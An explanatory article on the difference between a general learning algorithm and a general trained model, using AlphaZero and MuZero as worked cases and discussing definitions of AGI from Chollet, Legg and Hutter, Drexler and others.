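# Generality of a learning algorithm and generality of the trained model

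## AlphaZero and MuZero as the worked case

AlphaZero, introduced by the AI company DeepMind in late 2017, is a program that learns to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In each game, it has beaten one of the strongest existing programs. Its successor MuZero, from 2019, added 57 Atari video games. DeepMind's researchers describe AlphaZero as a general algorithm, in that the same method worked for all three games. But the method produced a separate neural network for each game, and the network that plays chess cannot play Go. Whether AlphaZero counts as general or narrow therefore depends on whether one means the learning method or a trained network. The distinction matters for AI safety because some safety arguments rely on a system being narrow, and a limit in the learning method may behave quite differently from a limit in what the system was trained on.

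A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns data or experience into a trained model. It includes the rule for updating the parameters, the design of the network and settings such as the size of each update. The *training data* are everything the algorithm learns from, whether a fixed dataset or experience generated in an environment such as a game. The *trained model* is the network with its parameters fixed at the end of training. The *deployed system* is the trained model plus whatever is used with it, such as search, game rules, tools or further training. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data.

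### How AlphaZero learns

Game-playing programs have traditionally had two parts: a search function that looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function that gives each position a numerical score. Plaat, in the textbook *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In a conventional chess engine, people write most of the evaluation function by hand. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues replaced the handwritten function with a neural network trained from scratch.

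The network takes a board position *s* and returns a vector **p**, which gives a probability for every possible move, and a number *v*, which estimates the final result *z* (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win). The parameters are random at the start of training, so neither output is useful then.

Tree search improves on these first estimates. Before each move in training the program runs 800 simulations from the current position, the root of the tree. A simulation follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, write out the rule for choosing each move on the path, and for board games they keep AlphaZero's constants. The program takes the move *a* with the highest value of

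Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)) · C

Here Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum runs over all moves from *s*, and C is a factor that starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and the network gave some move a probability of 0.2. If none of the 100 tried the move, the second term is about 2.5, which is large enough to make the search try it. If 24 of them did, the term has shrunk to about 0.1, and from then on the choice depends mostly on Q.

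At the new position, the network outputs a new **p** and *v*, and the program averages *v* into the Q of every move on the path. If the path reaches the end of the game, the program uses the result under the rules instead of *v*. According to the documentation of the games research library OpenSpiel, older forms of Monte Carlo tree search estimate a position's value by playing random moves from it and start with equal probabilities for all moves. Here, *v* replaces the random play and **p** replaces the equal probabilities. After 800 simulations, the program computes a second vector of probabilities, **π**, based on how often the search went through each move at the root. **π** is normally better than **p** because it includes looking ahead.

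The program plays whole games in this way, using the same network for both sides. This is called self-play, and training uses no human games. The program mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root to keep the games varied. When a game ends, the rules determine *z*, and each position becomes a training example consisting of *s*, **π** and *z*.

Training then adjusts the parameters, written θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

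l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.64. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalizes large parameter values. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then moves it a small step that way. Each step uses 4,096 positions, and a full run takes 700,000 steps, or about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. The program plays its next games with the updated parameters. Because the search uses the network, improving the network also improves the search, which then produces better training targets.

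Nothing in the training loop refers to bishops or stones. The algorithm generates its own data during training, and the rules of whichever game the engineers have connected determine what those data are about.

### What the three games had in common

AlphaZero used the same loop, the same network architecture, the same 800 simulations, the same number and size of training steps and nearly all the same other settings for chess, shogi and Go. Its Go-only predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had more knowledge of Go built in. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, and AlphaGo Zero used this to make eight training positions out of each one. AlphaZero did not do this, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry.

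Silver and colleagues used a network architecture chosen for Go to play chess and shogi as well. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every point of the board, which suits Go because its rules are the same everywhere and concern neighbouring points. It suits chess less well, because a pawn promotes only on the last rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The architecture's success in chess and shogi is therefore better evidence of a general method than its success in Go.

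Several things did differ between games. The program had perfect knowledge of each game's rules, and used them during search to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The exploration noise varied with the typical number of legal moves. The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of parameter updates during training, also varied, though the published accounts disagree on this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gives the same rate for all three games and lists the noise as the only exception to using the same settings. The *Science* paper lists the schedule as a second exception. Matthew Lai, a co-author of both, posted the settings in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018). In those settings, Go starts at a learning rate ten times lower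 than chess and shogi, and the maximum length of a game also differs slightly.

The largest difference was in the networks' interface, meaning the form of their inputs and outputs. The input is a stack of planes, each a grid the size of the board that records one kind of fact. For chess, Silver and colleagues used 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, six for each player's pieces and two for repeated positions, which makes 112. Seven more record the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Go needs only one plane for each colour of stone in each of the last eight positions, plus one for whose turn it is.

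| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (board × planes) | 19 × 19 × 17 | 8 × 8 × 119 | 9 × 9 × 362 |
| Moves in the output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Noise parameter α | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum game length in moves | 722 | 512 | 512 |

The first layer of AlphaZero's chess network takes 119 input planes, but a Go position has 17, so the network cannot receive a Go position. Its output also has no way to represent placing a stone, because each of its 4,672 moves takes a piece from one square to another. An engineer could pad the Go planes with zeros and relabel the outputs, but the parameters would still come entirely from games of chess, and there is no reason to expect sensible Go moves from them.

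The encodings were also partly a matter of choice. Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi instead of the stacked planes. Training was slightly slower, but the final strength was almost the same.

### Training runs and match results

The preprint and the *Science* paper report different training runs and different matches, and later accounts often mix the two sets of figures.

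| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chips generating self-play games | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips training the network | 64 | 16 |
| Training time: chess | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Training time: shogi | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Training time: Go | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Chess against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |
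| Go against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won |

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for machine learning. Stockfish and Elmo were the reigning computer champions of chess and shogi. The AlphaGo Zero matches used an earlier, partly trained version of that program. In the preprint's training runs, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go.

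The Chessprogramming wiki records criticism of the preprint's chess match over its playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, and Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. For the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the same number of processor cores as in its own championship. They added matches from set openings and against a newer version of Stockfish, and AlphaZero won those too. These changes did not fully resolve the hardware question, because AlphaZero depends on TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use.

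The main evidence that the method is general is that nearly the same settings led from random play to championship strength in three games, and that repeated runs reached similar strength. The exact margin over Stockfish matters little for this question. The evidence is limited because all three are two-player board games on a grid, with no hidden information or chance, and AlphaZero had a perfect simulator for each.

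### What MuZero changed

MuZero removes the simulator from the search. AlphaZero consults the rules at three points in its tree: to find the position that follows a move, to list the legal moves, and to stop where the game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three with functions that the network learns. (They call the result a learned model, meaning a model of the game, which is only part of the trained model in the sense used here.)

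MuZero's network has three connected functions. The first turns the recent observations, a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. Search works as it does in AlphaZero, except that each step down the tree uses the second function instead of the game's rules.

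In training, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the network five steps ahead along the moves actually played, and compares its predictions at each step with the search's recommendation, the reward received and the eventual outcome. The hidden state only has to yield correct predictions of moves, values and rewards. It doesn't have to resemble a board or hold enough information to redraw one.

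The paper's abstract describes MuZero as working without any knowledge of the game rules, and that holds for the inside of the search tree. MuZero still gets a good deal from outside:

- the real game to play in, which returns observations, rewards and final results;
- the list of legal moves at the root, where the program can query the game (deeper in the tree it applies no such filter, since the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur);
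- an encoding of positions and moves that people designed for each board game.

The input encoding alone can contain knowledge of the rules. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the input from the last eight positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. They had to know that a draw can depend on what happened many moves earlier.

MuZero also moved part of the deployed system into the trained model. AlphaZero's search uses rules of chess written in ordinary code outside the network, which a programmer could read or replace, whereas MuZero's search relies on the network's learned parameters to predict how a game will unfold. More of what ties the system to one game therefore comes from training.

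MuZero matched AlphaZero on the board games and slightly outperformed it in Go, although its network used less computation per position. Each board game required 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training.

The Atari games were a different kind of problem, with one player, points scored throughout the game, and raw images as input. The network received the last 32 colour frames, at 96 by 96 pixels, and the accompanying actions. Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Across the 57 games, MuZero's median was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%. It beat the previous best method, R2D2, in 42 games; R2D2's median was 1,921% and its mean 4,025%. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which makes more use of old experience, reached a median of 731% with a hundredth of the game frames.

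Despite these averages, MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human scored 4,753, and practically zero in *Venture*. In *Skiing* and *Solaris* it did worse than random play. So the same algorithm, with the same settings and a full training run on each game, sometimes failed to produce a competent player.

Results also varied from run to run, so running the same algorithm on the same game can produce models of very different strength. The supplement to the later *Nature* version of the paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, reports ten separate runs on each of five games. The average score in *Ms. Pac-Man* was about 210,000 with a standard deviation of 15,500, while the average in *Q\*bert* was about 237,000 with a standard deviation of 193,000.

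How much of MuZero's skill came from the network and how much from the search also depended on the game. In Go, it kept getting stronger with longer searches, up to a hundred times the length of those in training. In Atari, the gain from more search was small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the network played well with almost no search. Removing the search therefore makes the system much weaker in Go but comparatively little weaker in Atari.

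MuZero used 50 simulations per move on Atari and 800 on the board games, and Atari also had a different formula for part of the loss and smaller training batches. Within Atari, however, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single configuration and input format for all 57 games. This makes Atari a cleaner case than the board games, where a chess network cannot take in a Go position. A network trained on *Breakout* could take in the screen of *Pong* without any conversion, and it is a *Breakout* network only because of the experience it learned from.

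### One training run for each game

Silver and colleagues write that they "trained separate instances of AlphaZero for chess, shogi, and Go", each starting from random parameters. MuZero also used a separate network for each game, with 8 TPUs for training and 32 for play per Atari game. MuZero's main results therefore rest on at least 60 networks, three for the board games and 57 for Atari, with no transfer of learning between them.

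Public descriptions easily blur the distinction between the learning algorithm and the trained model. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, a post that accompanied the *Science* paper, introduces "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to master three games. It later refers to the trained systems in the plural and describes AlphaZero's "ability to learn each game afresh". The later description is accurate, because a single learning algorithm produced a separate trained system for each game.

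The training loop does not require a separate network for each game; that was a design choice. A *Supplementary Note* comparing standard AlphaZero with a modified version describes one network trained jointly on Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello. The network has one extra input plane per game, set to 1 for the game in progress and 0 for the others. These games are much simpler than chess or Go, and the note presents the comparison only as a sanity check on a simplified implementation. Still, it shows that an algorithm of this family can train a single network on several games once someone gives the games a common input format.

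Julian Togelius, who works on game-playing AI at New York University, called AlphaZero "a clever algorithm" in *DeepMind's Go playing software can now beat you at two more games*, an article excerpted by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. He also pointed to the 5,000 TPUs it needed. Togelius was right to praise the algorithm, because AlphaZero is general only in its capacity to learn and must be trained from scratch for each new game.

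## General algorithms and general models defined

Training takes in data and returns a network, so one can write it as a function. If A is a learning algorithm, D the training data and b the budget for the run (computing, experience and engineering time), then

m = A(D, b)

where m is the trained model. With AlphaZero, one A produced three different models, and since "general" can describe either A or m, each needs its own definition.

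### The range of an algorithm and the range of a model

Both definitions start from a list of tasks, T. Each task t on the list needs a way of scoring a model, s(m, t), and a threshold c(t) at which the model counts as competent. The *range of a model* is the set of tasks on the list that it performs competently with its parameters unchanged:

R(m) = { t in T : s(m, t) ≥ c(t) }

The *range of an algorithm* is the set of tasks for which the algorithm, given data for that task and a budget b, produces a competent model:

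R(A, b) = { t in T : s(A(Dₜ, b), t) ≥ c(t) }

Dₜ is the data for task t. Testing a model's range means running a single network on every task in the list, while testing an algorithm's range means training a new network for each task. A model's range also depends on the compute budget for running it, since the strength of a Go network depends heavily on search. Two runs of one algorithm can differ widely in strength, as MuZero's did in *Q\*bert*, so a full statement of an algorithm's range should include the share of runs that must succeed.

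For AlphaZero, let T be the three board games and let the threshold be winning the published match against a leading program.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| Shogi network | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| Go network | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| AlphaZero's algorithm, one run per game | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |

The algorithm's row combines the diagonal entries of the three rows above it, where each network is matched with its own game. The "no" entries for these games need no experiment, because each network's interface fits only its own game. MuZero's Atari networks share an input format, so the off-diagonal entries in a 57-by-57 table of networks and games would have to be tested.

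Each choice in the definitions affects how many tasks an algorithm covers. For example, MuZero's algorithm covers 51 of 57 Atari games if the threshold is the human tester's score, but 42 if it must outscore R2D2, the previous best method.

The boundaries of a task matter just as much. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. OpenAI Five was competent at the restricted game against the opponents it met in its matches. It would fail on a list of tasks that includes the full game, or play against people who have studied its weaknesses.

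The range of an algorithm is almost meaningless without a stated budget. Chollet describes a very simple learner, a table that stores situations with good actions and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, because every situation would have a close match in it, and its range over video games would be complete. Its range would be small with the amount of data a real project can collect.

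### The four combinations

A method and its product can each be narrow or general, which gives four combinations.

| | Narrow product | General product |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow method** | Deep Blue | disputed |
| **General method** | AlphaZero | large language model |

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has no learning algorithm in the sense used here, because its designers wrote its knowledge of chess into it by hand. Its "method" therefore has to mean its design. The product was narrow. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

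Deep Blue belongs in the row for narrow methods only if the method excludes the engineers who built it. Those engineers could have built something else, and Chollet argues that in such cases the general ability is theirs. If an engineer studies one kind of puzzle and writes a program to solve it, Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written down a proof.

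A large language model fills the general–general cell. Predicting text is a procedure that works on any body of writing, and a single resulting network can translate, summarise and write computer code without a change to its parameters. Its generality is still relative to a list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes the systems of its time as narrower overall than a well-educated adult and far better than one at some particular tasks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions.)

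The remaining cell, a general product from a narrow method, may be empty. One candidate is a system that people write by hand, one skill at a time, until it covers everything. Chollet traces this idea to early AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky, who saw the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs. Nobody has built a broadly competent system this way. A more extreme candidate comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that carries on any conversation by looking up stored replies. It learns nothing, and no one could build it because the table of replies would be too large.

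The definitions of range make it hard to find a narrow algorithm that produces a general model. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns a copy of the same broadly competent language model has a range at least as wide as the model's, even though it seems as narrow as a method can be, since it has only one possible output. For every task the language model can perform, the procedure returns a model that performs it. The same holds for any method that reliably produces a general model whatever data it receives.

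A general model can have a wider range than the algorithm that produced it only if success depends on data from other tasks. Suppose only 500 translated sentences exist for a rare language. Training a network from scratch on those sentences would produce nothing usable, but running the same algorithm on an enormous mixed collection of text that includes them might produce a model that translates the language passably. Translating the language is then within the model's range, but it is within the algorithm's range only if "the data for that task" means any data that help, rather than just the 500 sentences.

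### Learning and competence

People conflate the two kinds of generality in everyday talk about intelligence. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses this in a chapter of his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He begins with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence is similar. Both describe what a system can already do, and Drexler objects that this is only part of what people mean by intelligence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, although the child cannot yet do much, and they call an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, whether or not the expert is still learning.

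Learning and competence usually go together in people, but Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The scientist still produces excellent solutions but learns nothing lasting from them. Observers would still call this person intelligent, which suggests that even in humans, competence does not depend on continued learning.

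Drexler says the separation is standard practice in AI. Each released version of a program can be fixed. In reinforcement learning, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training and have no role afterwards. AlphaZero is an example, since its parameters stay fixed during its matches. Drexler adds that people learn from their own experience, one event after another, and pass on knowledge by teaching. AI developers can pool the experience of many copies working at once, as AlphaZero's developers did with self-play, and pass on the result as a file.

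Drexler insists on the distinction because it matters for control. If every competent system also kept learning, it would change as it worked and be harder to predict. He had already based a safety proposal on separating learning from competence in 2015.

The example of the forgetful scientist does not completely separate competence from learning. A scientist who takes the drug cannot form long-term memories but can still hold a problem in mind for several minutes, try an approach, see it fail and try another. Some networks with fixed parameters also adapt temporarily by using examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. The example therefore supports the claim that competence can exist without lasting change, but it doesn't show that a system with fixed parameters cannot pick up a skill for the length of a session.

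Psychologists drew a similar distinction long before. Legg and Hutter cite Raymond Cattell, who separated fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but usually has less crystallized intelligence. Most standard intelligence tests are what Legg and Hutter call static tests, which set one-off problems and record the answers. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling can do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after every attempt and measures how the person improves, though such tests cost more and leave more room for the examiner's bias. A static test is suited to measuring a model's range, but measuring an algorithm's range requires a dynamic test, with a training run in place of the examiner's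 feedback.

Chollet formalizes the distinction using three parts. A *task* presents situations, scores responses and returns feedback. A *skill program* maps situations to responses. An *intelligent system* produces skill programs and updates itself from the feedback. During training, the system generates a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the system updates itself before generating the next program. For evaluation, the system produces one last skill program, which responds to new situations without the system's involvement. In Chollet's own example, which could describe AlphaZero, an algorithm that trains networks for games is an intelligent system, and the network it outputs after a run on one game is a skill program.

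In Chollet's scheme, an intelligent system has an internal state that could carry experience from one game to the next. AlphaZero does not carry experience over because it starts training on each game from random parameters, which in his terms wipes its state between tasks.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a given scope of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks demand beyond that experience. This differs from range. Suppose a rival algorithm reached AlphaZero's strength in all three games after a thousandth as many games of self-play. With a large training budget, both would cover all three games, but Chollet would rate the rival far higher. Their ranges would differ only if the budget were cut until the rival alone still produced competent players. Because Chollet's definition also accounts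 for built-in knowledge, AlphaZero's perfect knowledge of the rules would count against it in a comparison with a program that had to discover them.

### How much time and data a learner may use

Legg and Hutter say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time allowed. One can require an agent to handle a task at once, after a short period of learning, or eventually. But an agent may handle a hard task at once only because it has experience, or eventually just by trying enough possible solutions. They settle on requiring the agent to learn as quickly as the problem permits.

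The range of a model is what it can do with no further training, that is, with a training budget of zero. The range of an algorithm is how many tasks it can learn to do within a given budget, and this number grows as the budget increases.

A recent dispute over whether human beings are general depends largely on this budget. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the AI can *learn* to do tasks or can *do* them straight away. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

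Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. An ordinary computer can now run a program that plays far better than he does, so they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. In the terms used here, they have raised the threshold c(t) from the strength of a human master, which puts chess within the human range, to that of a modern chess program, which puts it outside.

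Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025, and Elon Musk publicly sided with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. The brain could likewise learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

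Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither universal intelligence nor the generality that Hassabis describes. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains were, people would still have finite memory, time and attention, and could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides state a budget. Hassabis describes the range of human learning when b has no limit, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe it when b is what a person has, so both could be right. The reply also leaves the word "general" unable to distinguish a person from Deep Blue, because any physical system covers a vanishing share of T if T contains every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and propose to drop the word. They would aim instead for systems that can adapt to exceed humans at any human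 task and can also learn useful tasks outside the human domain.

Goldfeder and colleagues would measure such systems by how fast they learn new tasks. They argue that definitions based on what a system can do commit testers to an ever-growing list of benchmarks, whereas definitions based on learning give testers an obvious thing to measure. This advantage is smaller than it looks because testers still have to choose which tasks to teach, and Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks with "utility" without settling what that means.

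### The case for judging performance

There are good reasons to look only at what a system does and ignore how it came to be. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes this position. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which surveys such definitions, summarises their view as a focus on a system's capabilities and task performance rather than the processes behind them.

Their framework rates systems by depth of performance and by breadth, which is either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the resulting table, in which "virtuoso" means at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The table lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, as virtuoso narrow systems. It groups them together because it rates finished systems, even though engineers wrote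 Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand and AlphaGo learned much of its skill.

Judging a system by its trained model's performance is often the right choice for someone who uses a product or has to protect people from it. The effects of a fixed chess network come from its moves, regardless of how it was trained. Performance is also easier to test. Anyone with access to a model can try it on a list of tasks in an afternoon, but testing a learning algorithm takes a full training run for each task. Even Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when the system is only wanted for that task.

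Morris and colleagues also expect general systems to perform what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. Learning then counts as one of a system's capabilities, provided the system does it after release. AlphaZero's chess network gets no credit for this, because it takes no part in training a network to play Go.

*Defining AI Agents* also covers a 2025 paper by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to the strict division into narrow and general. They propose five levels of generality for AI agents, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. Defining range as a set of tasks fits their proposal well, because a set can be any size. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of AGI definitions, Morris and colleagues allow that research into the inner workings of networks might one day make process-based definitions workable.

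*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a more detailed version of the performance view. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and its tests come from a century of research on human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, also proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

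*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the profile of 2024 and 2025 models on such tests as "jagged", with high scores in areas that depend on knowledge and severe deficits elsewhere, notably in long-term memory storage. Drexler's scientist has lost this same ability. A performance test can therefore detect the absence of lasting learning if it includes tasks that require such learning. The scientist would still get full marks on a test made only of one-off problems.

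An audience member at Drexler's 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence* asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than one with only one of them. Drexler thought general learning algorithms were very plausible but doubted that universal competence was a coherent thing to train for. He answered that a learner has to be trained to do something, and that no single reward covers organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, which he saw as separate tasks.

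Language models have weakened Drexler's answer. A network trained only to predict text learns a good deal of organic chemistry and ancient Greek, because people have written about both. His answer fits tennis-playing robots better, since reading about tennis does not teach a machine to move a racket.

### Scoring an algorithm and its product with one formula

Legg and Hutter set out to measure the intelligence of any machine with a single number. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An *environment* is whatever supplies the observations and rewards, such as a game. The formula is

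Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. An environment that needs a program one bit longer gets half the weight.

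The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct. Because the formula gives simple environments more weight, agents that tend to guess the simple pattern score higher. The unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure, since the theorem concerns averages that treat all problems equally.

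Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a primitive learner that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action in each situation. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but it gets a higher score because it learns simple regularities in a great many environments.

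A small example shows how much depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose there are three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A frozen specialist earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. In each environment, a learner starts from scratch, loses some reward while it learns, and earns a total of 0.8.

| Environment | Weight | Frozen specialist | Learner |
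|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.8** |

The specialist could be a product of the learner. Suppose the learner trains in environment 1 until it plays perfectly, and its parameters are then fixed. Its result there rises from 0.8 to 1 because it no longer loses reward to early mistakes, but it can no longer learn the other two environments. The same algorithm therefore scores 0.8 if the agent is the learner and 0.5 if the agent is the trained network. Similarly, AlphaZero's score is undefined until we specify whether π is the training loop, which can learn in every new environment, or the finished chess network.

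Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over adaptability. This is a fair criticism of the informal definition, which mentions only achieving goals, but less fair of the formula. The formula counts rewards from the first moment in an environment, including while the agent is still learning, so an agent that adapts faster scores higher.

The weights are easier to criticize. If environment 1 had a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the specialist would score 0.9 and beat the learner, whose score would still be 0.8. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of two agents can change with the reference machine, roughly the programming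 language used to measure program length. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

The formula is also limited because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition and leave a practical test to later work. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that building such a test was not straightforward, because one can only approach the true value step by step. The formula is therefore most useful for reasoning about simple imagined agents.

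### Four hard cases

Before the first training step, AlphaZero's chess network has random parameters and plays at about the level of chance, except that search might let it find a checkmate one move away. Its range over the three games is 0 of 3, smaller than that of the trained chess network. The untrained network is not general, even though it could become many things, because what it becomes depends on the algorithm and the data, and neither is in the network. Drexler's child is a misleading comparison here because a child has a built-in ability to learn, while the untrained network cannot change its own parameters.

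Suppose someone packages AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go networks with a small program that checks the board size and passes the position to the right network. The deployed system now covers all three games, as the algorithm does. In the example with three environments, a bundle of three perfect specialists would score 1 and beat the learner's 0.8. But the bundle cannot play a fourth game, while the algorithm can at least train a new network for it and may succeed. For this reason, Chollet wants to test systems on tasks that their developers did not know about in advance. Legg and Hutter's full formula has a similar effect, because it sums over infinitely many environments and any bundle of fixed specialists would cover only some of them.

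The bundle is as general as a single network with the same range, because the definition of a model's range does not depend on internal structure. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models resemble a bundle internally, since they route each input to specialised subsets of their parameters. If the task list contains only chess, shogi and Go, the bundle is as general as the list allows. If that standard seems too low, the sensible response is to use a longer list.

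Suppose a company sells the chess network together with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, the rules of shogi and Go, and access to the chips that DeepMind used. On the first day, the product plays only chess. If the training times in the *Science* paper are a guide, it could also play shogi after 12 hours and Go after another 13 days. The chess network's range stays at one game of three because the algorithm trains new networks for the other games, but the range of the deployed system grows with the time and computing power the owner uses. On a laptop, training would take so long that the product would in practice remain a chess program.

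The learning loop need not run inside the deployed product. Drexler expects developers to gather data from many copies of a product, train an improved version centrally, test it and send it out as an update, which he thinks works better than letting each copy modify itself. A customer's program may then gain the ability to play Go through an update, even though the program itself never learns. Whether the product counts as narrow depends on whether one includes the developer's training centre in the deployed system. Drexler also argues that developing a new capability need not change the system that develops it. AlphaZero supports this, since its learning algorithm is the same after training a Go network as it was before.

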